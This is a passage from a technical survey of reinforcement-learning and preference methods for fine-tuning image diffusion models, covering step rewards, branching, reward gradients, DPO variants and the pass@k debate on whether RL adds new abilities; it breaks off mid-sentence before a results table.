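Step rewards also revealed a problem with the noise. At Flow-GRPO's level of a = 0.7, nearly every path lost score at one of the last steps, so training gave the model many examples of making the picture worse there and almost none of making it better. Deng and colleagues adjust the noise separately for each step, raising it a little while gains and losses are roughly balanced and lowering it otherwise. This improved training further, although step rewards beat Flow-GRPO even with the original noise.

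Savani and colleagues use the same kind of gain but divide it by one standard deviation for all the steps together, whereas DenseGRPO uses a separate one for each step. If early gains are typically around 0.2 and late ones around 0.01, DenseGRPO's scaling makes both equally important and magnifies random variation in the late steps. A single standard deviation keeps the early gains twenty times as large as the late ones. Savani and colleagues report faster learning and a higher final reward than Flow-GRPO.

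Rewarding each step for its own gain is greedy, since a step gets no credit for making later improvements possible. Savani and colleagues cite a proof that greedy training comes close to the best result when gains never turn negative and shrink in a regular way as a path continues. They haven't verified these conditions for their rewards, and the dips in their examples break the first one. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) instead turns the final reward into a forward-looking value for each step.

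### Branching paths

TempFlow-GRPO turns He and colleagues' measurement into a training method. The sampler follows the ODE to a chosen step, branches there by adding different noise to several copies, and then follows the ODE to the end. Any difference between the final scores must come from the noise added at the branching point, so an ordinary reward model can be used to judge that step. The method repeats this at every step. A group still has 24 pictures, from four starting noises with six branches each, and TempFlow-GRPO compares only branches with the same starting noise. It also multiplies each step's update by the noise level, which removes the bias towards late steps.

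After 3,800 training steps, TempFlow-GRPO scored 0.97 on GenEval and Flow-GRPO scored 0.88. TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.95 in about 2,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed 5,600. Much of the improvement came from the simplest change, weighting by noise, which alone had raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92 after 1,200 steps. Branching added about five points, and the comparison within each starting noise added about two. Branching makes each training step take more compute, because the model has to complete pictures from every branching point. He and colleagues also found that TempFlow-GRPO did better per GPU-hour with PickScore as the reward, though its final score was only about 1.7% higher than Flow-GRPO's.

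*TreeGRPO* (Ding and Ye, 2025) also uses branches to save computation. Its sampler adds noise only in a short window of consecutive steps, and every path splits at each step in the window. With two branches per split and a three-step window, one starting noise leads to eight images. Eight separate 10-step paths would need 80 runs of the network. If the window covers steps 4 to 6, the tree needs only 42, because the paths share their early steps. An earlier window saves less, with 63 runs needed if it covers steps 1 to 3. The method chooses early windows more often because early steps determine the layout, where there is most to correct.

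The final scores then pass back up the tree. Each picture gets an advantage based on how its score compares with the others for the same prompt, and a step that leads to a split gets the average advantage of its branches, weighted by their probabilities. If two equally likely branches have advantages of +1.2 and −0.4, the step before them gets +0.4. A good early step can therefore receive a positive advantage even when one of its branches scores poorly. Ding and Ye report training 2.4 times as fast as with earlier GRPO methods.

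*Reward Score Matching* (2026) derives two branching methods, TempFlow-GRPO and BranchGRPO (which splits its paths repeatedly), from the same estimator. The estimator follows several branches forward to find which direction raises the reward.

### Noise in only a few steps

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) keeps separate paths but limits the randomness to a window of four steps out of 25. Only these steps have likelihoods, so training only has to cover them. The window starts at the noisy end and moves one step towards the finished picture after every 25 training iterations, so the model is trained on layout first and details later.

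Li and colleagues compared the method with DanceGRPO on FLUX:

| Method | Steps updated | Network runs per picture | Seconds per iteration | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | – | – | – | 1.088 |
| DanceGRPO | 14 | 25 | 291 | 1.436 |
| DanceGRPO, fewer steps | 4 | 25 | 150 | 1.335 |
| MixGRPO | 4 | 25 | 149 | 1.645 |
| MixGRPO-Flash, fixed window | 4 | 8 | 83 | 1.624 |

The third row separates the effect of updating fewer steps from that of restricting the noise to the steps being trained. DanceGRPO becomes as fast as MixGRPO when it updates four steps, so updating fewer steps explains the time saved. But DanceGRPO's score then falls, while MixGRPO scores higher than DanceGRPO does with either setting. Restricting the noise must therefore help as well, probably because less of the variation in the final score comes from steps that the update ignores.

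MixGRPO-Flash saves more time by switching to a faster ODE solver after the window, which takes fewer and larger steps. The solver can't be used before the window because its small errors grow when noise follows them, and the images become too poor to score reliably. Keeping the window fixed on the earliest steps leaves the most steps for the fast solver.

ImageReward was one of the training rewards in this comparison, so testing on it favors the trained models. In another run, Li and colleagues trained on HPS-v2.1 alone. The ImageReward score still rose, to 1.396 with MixGRPO and 1.141 with DanceGRPO, but the UnifiedReward score stayed at FLUX's original 3.370 with MixGRPO and fell to 3.270 with DanceGRPO.

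### Doing without the stochastic equation

He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, question whether flow models need an SDE at all. They show that when the policy changes little between updates, SDE-based training amounts to pulling the ODE's next image towards noisy neighbours with good final scores and pushing it away from those with bad ones. Neighbours can also come from elsewhere. Neighbor GRPO makes them by slightly changing the starting noise,

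$$\varepsilon_i=\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,\varepsilon^*+\sigma\,\delta_i,$$

where ε\* is common to the group and δᵢ is fresh noise for each picture. All 12 paths in a group then follow the ODE.

GRPO still needs probabilities, so the method invents some for training. It picks one path as the *anchor* and imagines that, at each step, the anchor could leap to any path in the group, with nearer ones more likely:

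$$\pi(i)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x^{(i)}-x^{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-\lVert x^{(k)}-x^{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2)}.$$

If the group had only two paths, a squared distance of 1 apart, the anchor would stay where it is with probability 0.73 and jump to the other path with probability 0.27. The anchor never actually jumps, but raising the probability of a good neighbour changes the weights so that the anchor moves closer to it. Only the anchor depends on the current weights, so one pass through the network compares it with the whole group, whereas SDE methods need a pass for every image.

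With four anchors per group and a fast eight-step solver, an iteration of Neighbor GRPO on FLUX took 45 seconds, versus 238 for DanceGRPO. Much of the saving comes from those two settings, since an iteration took 142 seconds with 25 steps and all 12 paths as anchors. These timings don't match Li and colleagues' measurements, so they can't be used to rank Neighbor GRPO against MixGRPO's fastest version. Neighbor GRPO still applies the final advantage to every step, so it speeds up training without identifying which steps contributed to the reward.

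Changing the starting noise more, with a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.3, raised the score on the training reward but lowered it on two of the three measures that training hadn't used. In the full comparison, Neighbor GRPO's fastest version scored slightly lower than DanceGRPO on HPS-v2.1 (0.366 against 0.371) but higher on UnifiedReward (3.334 against 3.156), which was not a training reward. He and colleagues also asked 46 people to choose between pairs of pictures. The participants preferred Neighbor GRPO's in 72% of comparisons with one rival method and 61% with the other.

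## Reward gradients, preference pairs and training on re-noised images

DDPO and Flow-GRPO need the probability of every denoising step, but other methods don't. Many scorers are neural networks, so some methods differentiate the score to find how each pixel should change to raise it. Others learn from pairs of images or build the reward into the ordinary diffusion loss.

### Differentiating the reward

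A picture $x_0$ depends on the generator's weights θ, and its score r depends on the picture. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c)=\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0}r(x_0,c).$$

The last factor has one entry for every value in the picture, or 786,432 entries for a colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels.

Suppose an "image" is one number, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its reward is −(x − 2)². The true gradient of the expected reward with respect to the mean is 4. A draw of 0.5 gives a reward gradient of −2 × (0.5 − 2) = 3, and a draw of −0.5 gives 5. The policy gradient, with the average reward of −5 as its baseline, gives 1.4 and 0.6 for the same two draws. The policy gradient estimates also average 4, but their variance is about ten times that of the reward gradients.

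Xu and colleagues introduced this approach for text-to-image models in 2023 with ReFL, a method they published with ImageReward. At any point in sampling, a diffusion model can predict the clean picture directly. With 40 sampling steps, predictions from the first 15 steps all scored badly, and good pictures stood out clearly only after step 30. ReFL therefore stops at a random step between 30 and 40, scores the predicted picture and sends the gradient back through that one step. It also keeps training on ordinary captioned pictures to slow overfitting.

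Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, sent the reward gradient back through all 50 steps of the sampler, a method they call DRaFT. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that doing this directly for Stable Diffusion would need about 1 terabyte of memory. Training only a small set of added weights (LoRA) halves this. Gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed, brings it down to 15 gigabytes. Both teams used these two techniques.

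DRaFT raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4. AlignProp, the method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, reached an HPSv2 score in 48 minutes that took DDPO about 23 hours on the same four GPUs.

### How many steps to differentiate

Clark and colleagues got better results when the gradient covered only the last sampling steps. The gradient's size exploded as they included more steps, and the aesthetic score was worse with more than 10. Capping the gradient's size only partly fixed this. Using the last step alone gave the best reward for the compute. Training on that step still changes more than fine detail, because the same weights run at every step. When they switched the trained weights on for only part of the sampling, they found that the early steps had changed as well as the late ones.

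Another version, DRaFT-LV, makes several slightly noisy copies of the finished image, removes the noise from each and combines the gradients. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast as plain last-step training while using about 10% more compute.

The other two teams disagree about the last step. Xu and colleagues found that training on it alone was very unstable and gave bad results. In AlignProp's experiments, the average HPSv2 reward after 100 epochs was 2.91 with one step, 3.14 with ten, and 3.30 when the number of steps varied randomly up to 50. Always using all the steps was worst, because within two epochs the model produced the same image for every prompt. The teams used different training settings, and nobody has isolated the cause. All three agree that sending the gradient through a fixed, complete chain is either unnecessary or harmful.

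People liked the results, at least before the models were over-optimised. In comparisons with 500 responses each, they preferred the image quality of AlignProp to that of DDPO 82.4% of the time and to that of ReFL 71.2% of the time. Clark and colleagues' largest model, trained on a mixture of three scorers, almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original model did so less than half the time. The trained model also sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple style.

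With longer training on the aesthetic score, the DRaFT variants and ReFL all collapsed to near-identical pictures with high scores. Clark and colleagues found that shrinking the added weights after training worked better than a KL penalty or early stopping. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang et al., 2026) instead reuses stored samples from earlier in training, which helps the model keep producing varied images as the reward rises.

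The reward must be differentiable, which excludes a count of boxes or an edit distance, though a smooth substitute sometimes exists. Clark and colleagues used a detector's confidence to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market, and a differentiable version of JPEG to produce simple images.

### Sharp rewards

Researchers also follow a scorer's gradient to construct *adversarial examples*, images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Clark and colleagues showed the connection by rewarding a generator when a classifier labelled its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The animals kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures.

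Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward hacking in these methods has the same source. They define the *sharpness* of a reward as the largest drop that a small change to the picture can cause:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Big].$$

If a picture scores 0.30 and a barely visible change can lower the score to 0.22, its sharpness is the difference, 0.08. A high score that drops so easily probably has little to do with what people see.

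To test this, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2 and tracked sharpness alongside PickScore and ImageReward, which the training didn't use. Over the course of training, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. Many things change together during training, so these correlations don't establish that sharpness causes the decline.

Kim and Sim's remedy provides stronger evidence. At each update, they change the picture slightly in the direction that lowers its score most, do the same to the generator's weights, and use the gradient computed at the changed picture and weights. The reward model needs no retraining. On HPSv2's prompts, this raised AlignProp's HPS-v2.1 score from 24.9 to 32.0 and its ImageReward score from 0.03 to 0.53. But AlignProp was a weak baseline here, scoring only slightly above the untrained model's 23.6. The gains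 were smaller with ReFL, a much stronger baseline at 35.0. Its HPS-v2.1 score rose by 0.9 points and its ImageReward score from 0.79 to 0.90. Kim and Sim also ran a human study, but they regard it as supporting evidence because it had only 17 participants.

### Learning from pairs without a reward model

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists several drawbacks of reinforcement learning with a reward model. Every update needs fresh samples, training requires several large networks, and the policy can exploit the reward model's flaws. DPO avoids these problems for text by training directly on pairs of better and worse answers, but its loss requires the probability of each answer.

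Wallace and colleagues' Diffusion-DPO, from 2023, replaces the missing probability with the variational bound. It adds noise to both pictures in a pair and measures how well the policy and the reference model undo it. For a model that predicts velocities, let

$$d(x)=\lVert v_{\text{ref}}(x_t)-v\rVert^2-\lVert v_\theta(x_t)-v\rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy picture and v the correct velocity. This is positive when the policy predicts better than the reference model. The loss is then

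$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(x^+)-d(x^-)\,]\big),$$

with x⁺ the preferred picture and x⁻ the rejected one. Suppose the reference model's error is 1.0 on both, and the policy's is 0.9 on the preferred picture and 1.1 on the rejected one. With β = 10, the expression in the brackets comes to 2 after multiplication, and the loss is 0.13, compared with 0.69 before training. As with text, only the relative change affects the loss.

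*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presents D3PO, which, like DDPO, treats denoising as a series of decisions. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), D3PO differs from Diffusion-DPO mainly in that it trains on the noisy images the model produced while generating each picture, whereas Diffusion-DPO adds new noise to the finished picture. Training on the whole denoising sequence at once would take more than 100 gigabytes of memory, so D3PO applies the preference loss to one step at a time. It therefore treats each step that led to the preferred picture as better than the matching step for the other picture, even if the difference arose at another step.

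D3PO suits goals that have no good scorer. Yang and colleagues used people's choices between images to reduce malformed hands and bodies and to make images safer, without first collecting the large dataset needed to train a reward model.

Training on preference pairs improves a model more than supervised fine-tuning on good examples alone. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares several methods on SDXL, an open diffusion model. On three sets of prompts, the original model's average ImageReward scores were 0.51, 0.67 and 0.60. Supervised fine-tuning raised them to 0.58, 0.70 and 0.70, and Diffusion-DPO to 0.76, 0.96 and 0.95. The paper's own method, which minimises a different divergence, reached 0.86, 1.02 and 1.04. ImageReward is an automatic scorer, but people also preferred the new method's pictures.

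Like all offline training data, stored pairs don't show the current policy's own mistakes. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRAFT* that preference datasets also have to be large and are often uneven in quality. Refreshing the pairs helps, but a person or a model must then judge the new images, and using a reward model brings its flaws back into training.

### Adding noise to good and bad pictures

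DiffusionNFT combines fresh samples with the ordinary diffusion loss. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, generate a group of pictures for each prompt with any sampler they like, score them and discard the paths. They convert each raw score to a number r between 0 and 1:

$$r=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{raw}}-\text{group mean}}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where Z sets the scale. An average picture gets 0.5. They then add noise to the pictures and train on

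$$L=r\,\lVert v^{+}-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v^{-}-v\rVert^2,$$

with

$$v^{+}=(1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}+\beta v_\theta,\qquad v^{-}=(1+\beta)v_{\text{old}}-\beta v_\theta.$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the copy that generated the pictures. With β = 1, v⁺ is simply the policy's prediction, and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of the old one. Each picture then pulls the policy's prediction towards

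$$v_{\text{old}}+(2r-1)(v-v_{\text{old}}).$$

For example, if the velocity were a single number, the old prediction might be 0.8. A good picture with r = 1 and a correct velocity of 1.0 moves the prediction to 1.0. A bad picture with r = 0 and a correct velocity of 0.6 also moves it to 1.0, by pushing it away from 0.6. A picture with r = 0.5 leaves it at 0.8.

Without the second term, which uses the bad pictures, the reward collapsed almost at once, whereas language models can learn quite well from their good answers alone. Training also depends on how quickly the generating copy follows the policy. Replacing the copy after every round gave fast early progress and then a collapse, while updating it very slowly made training slow. Zheng and colleagues start with fast updates and slow them down later.

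DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO on four single-reward tasks. On GenEval, it raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. DiffusionNFT also works without classifier-free guidance, which requires a second prediction at every step. The model started at 0.24 without guidance, compared with 0.63 with it, so training had to make up for the missing guidance as well as improve on the guided score.

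In a longer run, Zheng and colleagues trained one model on three preference and similarity scorers, then added GenEval and text rendering as rewards. The model scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text. Its score on ImageReward, which wasn't a training reward, was 1.49, compared with 0.85 for the original model with guidance. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of the path.

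### Faster training, faster drift

Single rewards gave a less happy result. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text in pictures and then scored its pictures for ordinary prompts. Their comparison includes Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), which weights the denoising loss of each re-noised picture by its advantage:

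| Training for text rendering | Text accuracy | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| AWM, no guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 | 20.82 |
| AWM, guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 22.36 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| Centered Reward Distillation | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

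DiffusionNFT and AWM without guidance scored highest on text and by far the lowest on image quality. The AWM results suggest that re-noising itself did not cause the low image quality, since AWM with guidance scored high on both.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), starts from the same formula as DPO, which expresses the reward as a scaled log-ratio between the policy and the reference model plus an uncomputable term for the prompt. Subtracting the group average removes that term. CRD estimates the log-ratio from denoising errors, much as Diffusion-DPO does, and calls the result $\hat R$. In its simplest form, the loss for a group of K pictures is

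$$L=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[(r_i-\bar r)-(\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})\Big]^2.$$

The loss depends only on whether the differences between the estimates match the differences between the rewards. If three pictures have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, estimates of 3, 2 and 1 therefore give a loss of zero. PRDP, described in the earlier section on denoising as decisions, makes the same comparison with two pictures.

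Most of the protection against drift comes from additions to this loss. One copy of the model generates images, while another, updated more slowly, serves as the moving reference. When the reference copy was updated too quickly, the model generated plain text on flat backgrounds. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the original model with guidance, because the original generates poor images without it. The penalty is stronger for images with high rewards, which leaves the policy freer to change the bad ones.

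CRD scored 0.93 on GenEval and beat DiffusionNFT on ImageReward and PickScore. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty matched or beat CRD on both training rewards and scored higher on ImageReward, so CRD's main advantage over it is speed. Zhu and colleagues' DiffusionNFT run reached only 0.92 on GenEval, compared with 0.98 in the original paper, so small differences between these methods are hard to interpret.

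### Combining specialists

When a model is trained on several rewards, optimizing one can lower its score on another. In *Flow-OPD*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added rewards to a Flow-GRPO run one at a time. The model scored 0.94 on GenEval when that was the only reward. Its GenEval score fell to 0.89 when they added text rendering, 0.82 when they added PickScore, and 0.73 when they added the image-quality score DeQA.

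Flow-OPD instead carries on-policy distillation over from language models. Flow-GRPO first trains a specialist for each reward. A student then generates pictures by the random sampler, and for each prompt the relevant specialist predicts a velocity at every noisy image on the student's path. The KL divergence between student and specialist has the same closed form as Flow-GRPO's penalty, so the system can minimise it directly instead of using a policy gradient:

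$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[w(t)\,\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{teacher}}\rVert^2\big].$$

Another teacher, trained for image quality, supervises the student on all prompts. The student starts from the specialists' merged weights or from supervised training on their images.

| Model | GenEval | Text accuracy | DeQA | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 21.64 |
| Specialist for that column | 0.94 | 0.92 | 4.23 | 23.19 |
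| Flow-GRPO on mixed rewards | 0.73 | 0.83 | 4.33 | 21.84 |
| The same, starting from merged weights | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.18 | 21.87 |
| Flow-OPD, starting from merged weights | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.31 | 23.05 |

The fourth row shows that merging accounts for only part of the gain. The student mainly combines its teachers' skills. Fang and colleagues say that it surpasses them, but the gap is tiny on three of the four measures. Zheng and colleagues reached similar GenEval and text scores without distillation or specialists, by training one model on five rewards in stages.

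### Comparing the methods

The choice of method depends first on the reward. Reward gradients cannot be used when the reward is a detector count or a spelling check, and preference pairs are a better fit when only people can judge whether the goal has been met.

| Method | Must the reward be differentiable? | Does it store the denoising path? | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients (DDPO, Flow-GRPO) | No | Yes | High: many samples and noisy gradients | All steps share one score; quality or variety falls without a KL penalty |
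| Reward gradients (ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp) | Yes | Only the steps it differentiates | Few samples; memory grows with the number of steps | Near-identical pictures; exploits sharp regions of the reward |
| Stored pairs (Diffusion-DPO) | No reward needed | No | No sampling in training, but a large dataset | Outdated pictures and uneven labels |
| Pairs with paths (D3PO) | No reward needed | Yes | Human choices for new pictures | All steps share one preference |
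| Re-noised pictures (DiffusionNFT, CRD) | No | No | 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO for DiffusionNFT | Rapid drift; collapse without the bad pictures |
| Distillation from specialists (Flow-OPD) | No | Yes | Must train every specialist first | Depends on the quality of the specialists |

The speedups reported for DRaFT and DiffusionNFT come from separate experiments, so they don't show which method is faster. DRaFT's 200-fold speedup over DDPO was measured on an aesthetic score with 45 prompts and an older model, while DiffusionNFT was compared with Flow-GRPO.

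## Whether reward training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Reinforcement learning greatly raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval. The model may have learned to solve problems that it couldn't solve before, or it may now succeed on most attempts at problems that it used to solve only occasionally. Either change would raise the average score over single attempts, so researchers give the original model many attempts at each problem and compare its results with the trained model's.

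### Pass@k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k outputs for a prompt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.01 on that problem but a pass@256 of 0.92.

Since p is unknown, researchers draw n samples, count the m correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

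The ratio is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct one. With 2 correct in 32 samples,

$$\text{pass@}8 = 1-\frac{24\times 23}{32\times 31}\approx 0.44.$$

Putting the observed rate of 2/32 into the simpler formula gives 0.40, because that estimate is too low on average.

Training that only makes existing successes more frequent raises pass@1 while pass@k at large k stays flat or falls, whereas training that creates new successes raises both. But repeated failure doesn't prove that success is impossible, since a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of 2%.

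### The dispute over language models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained on verifiable rewards with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew, with a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

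The trained models' answers also had high probability under the base model. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training had made the model find its existing solutions more efficiently, without adding new ones. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

ProRL (2025) reached the opposite conclusion after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer and on more varied tasks. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve even with extensive sampling.

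Another objection is that pass@k counts lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that the trained models do better at every k. Luck probably doesn't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, though. They read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. Their results also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

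### What the 2026 experiments settled

Some of the original evidence was weaker than it looked. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tested nine public models at the usual limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one fell behind its base model by a statistically significant margin, and the gap was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. The length limit matters because base models tend to write longer answers, and answers that are cut off count as wrong. One trained model's pass@k curve crossed its base model's with a limit of 32,000 tokens, but not with a limit of 8,000.

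Yang then used the higher limit on 1,060 competition problems. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, including ProRL's, fell behind their base model. ProRL's model was 11.4 points ahead at k = 1 but 2.1 points behind at k = 128. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the results did not support a loss. The ProRL result is evidence against a general expansion of ability in competition mathematics, but the problems did not cover the other subjects in ProRL's training.

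The losses came from a few problems. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solved 33 problems that ProRL's model never solved, and ProRL's model solved 11 that the base model never solved. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times, but ProRL's model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On the problems that only the base model solved, ProRL's model usually settled on a single wrong answer. When Yang gave it the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some of these problems, it finished correctly only 17% of the time.

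*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces such losses to updates on problems the model can already solve. If one answer in eight is correct, the estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, so more training on that problem can't raise it but keeps narrowing the model's range of answers. In the paper's run on a 7-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

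After training, the model also solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost more problems than it gained. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no correct answer among eight, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it produces no update from such a group. Chen and colleagues skip the subtraction and give every wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes those answers less likely. Their full method scored 63.3% at k = 256 on AIME 2025, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. It solved three more problems than the base model, and its pass@1 was slightly below GRPO's.

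Clearer evidence of new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know everything the model saw in its original training. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. Solving the hardest problems one step at a time would have taken more than the 256 tokens allowed. The original model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each, but after reinforcement learning it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" into "a" directly. Training only on the model's own successful attempts produced many more invalid shortcuts than reinforcement learning did. The researchers found a similar effect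 when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, to simplify logic circuits.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the difficulty of the training problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones. The effect also depends on the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32 on school mathematics, while applying it directly to the pretrained model raised both.

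Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, mainly by combining steps it already knows, when the training problems are hard but not impossible for it. In the standard mathematics runs, most of the gain is greater reliability. The comparisons with real language models only go up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much of R1-Zero's gain came from abilities its base model already had.

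### Six skills in one image model

For image generators, whether reward training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable depends on the skill. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO training on GenEval's detector reward. They used GenEval's 553 official prompts, none of which appeared in training, and gave both models the same 32 starting noises for each prompt. They counted an image as correct only if it contained exactly the requested number of each object. This rule is stricter than GenEval's own and lowers both models' scores.

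| Skill | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@32 before | Pass@32 after | Original samples needed to match one from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 | More than 128 |
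| Right colour on the right object | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 31 |

Zhang and Liu call the change in the first four skills *sharpening*, because the original model could already draw almost every prompt within 32 tries, which left little room for anything else. They call the change in the fifth skill, position, *unlocking*, and the change in the sixth, class colour binding, a mixture of the two. The overall figure of 31 samples doesn't describe any of the six skills.

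The original model failed 31 of the 100 position prompts in all 32 samples. The trained model solves those 31 prompts 93% of the time, about as often as it solves the position prompts that the original model sometimes got right. On the other five skills, success after training depends heavily on success before it. The trained model averages 31% on prompts that the original model never solved and 93% on those it solved 9 to 16 times.

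The original model solves 20 of the 31 prompts at least once in 128 samples, so it could already solve most of them, though rarely. The trained model solves the other 11 in 92% of samples. For "a dog right of a tie", the original model usually draws a dog wearing a tie. Across the 31 prompts, it places the objects correctly in 5% of the pictures that contain both, compared with 98% after training.

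The evidence from text rendering is also mixed. On 200 new prompts, training raised the share of samples with exact spelling from 19% to 64%, and pass@32 (the share of prompts with at least one correct result in 32 samples) from 0.79 to 0.97. Of the 42 texts the original model never spelled correctly, the trained model spelled 37 correctly at least once, but its average success rate on the 42 was only 35%.

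### Why success can spread to unsolved prompts

The model can't learn an arrangement by comparing pictures within a group if none of them contains it. The reward gives partial credit for drawing both objects, but that credit doesn't depend on where they are. The sampler's noise level is also fixed, so the model can't learn to try more varied pictures when every one fails.

Zhang and Liu's explanation is that all prompts share the same weights. An update on prompt c, with step size η, changes the log-probability of a picture y′ for another prompt c′ by roughly

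$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid c')\cdot\nabla_\theta J(c).$$

This is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. If the model ignores the words "left of" in many prompts, a correction learned from a prompt about a cup and a plate can also help with one about a zebra and a bed. The effect requires a weakness common to many prompts, some successes to learn from, and enough such prompts in training. Position prompts met all three conditions and made up 41% of the training samples. Zhang and Liu didn't measure the gradients, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

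They also trained their own models on 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes. A short run on all skills, with 14,000 images, produced only sharpening. A longer run on position prompts alone gave these results:

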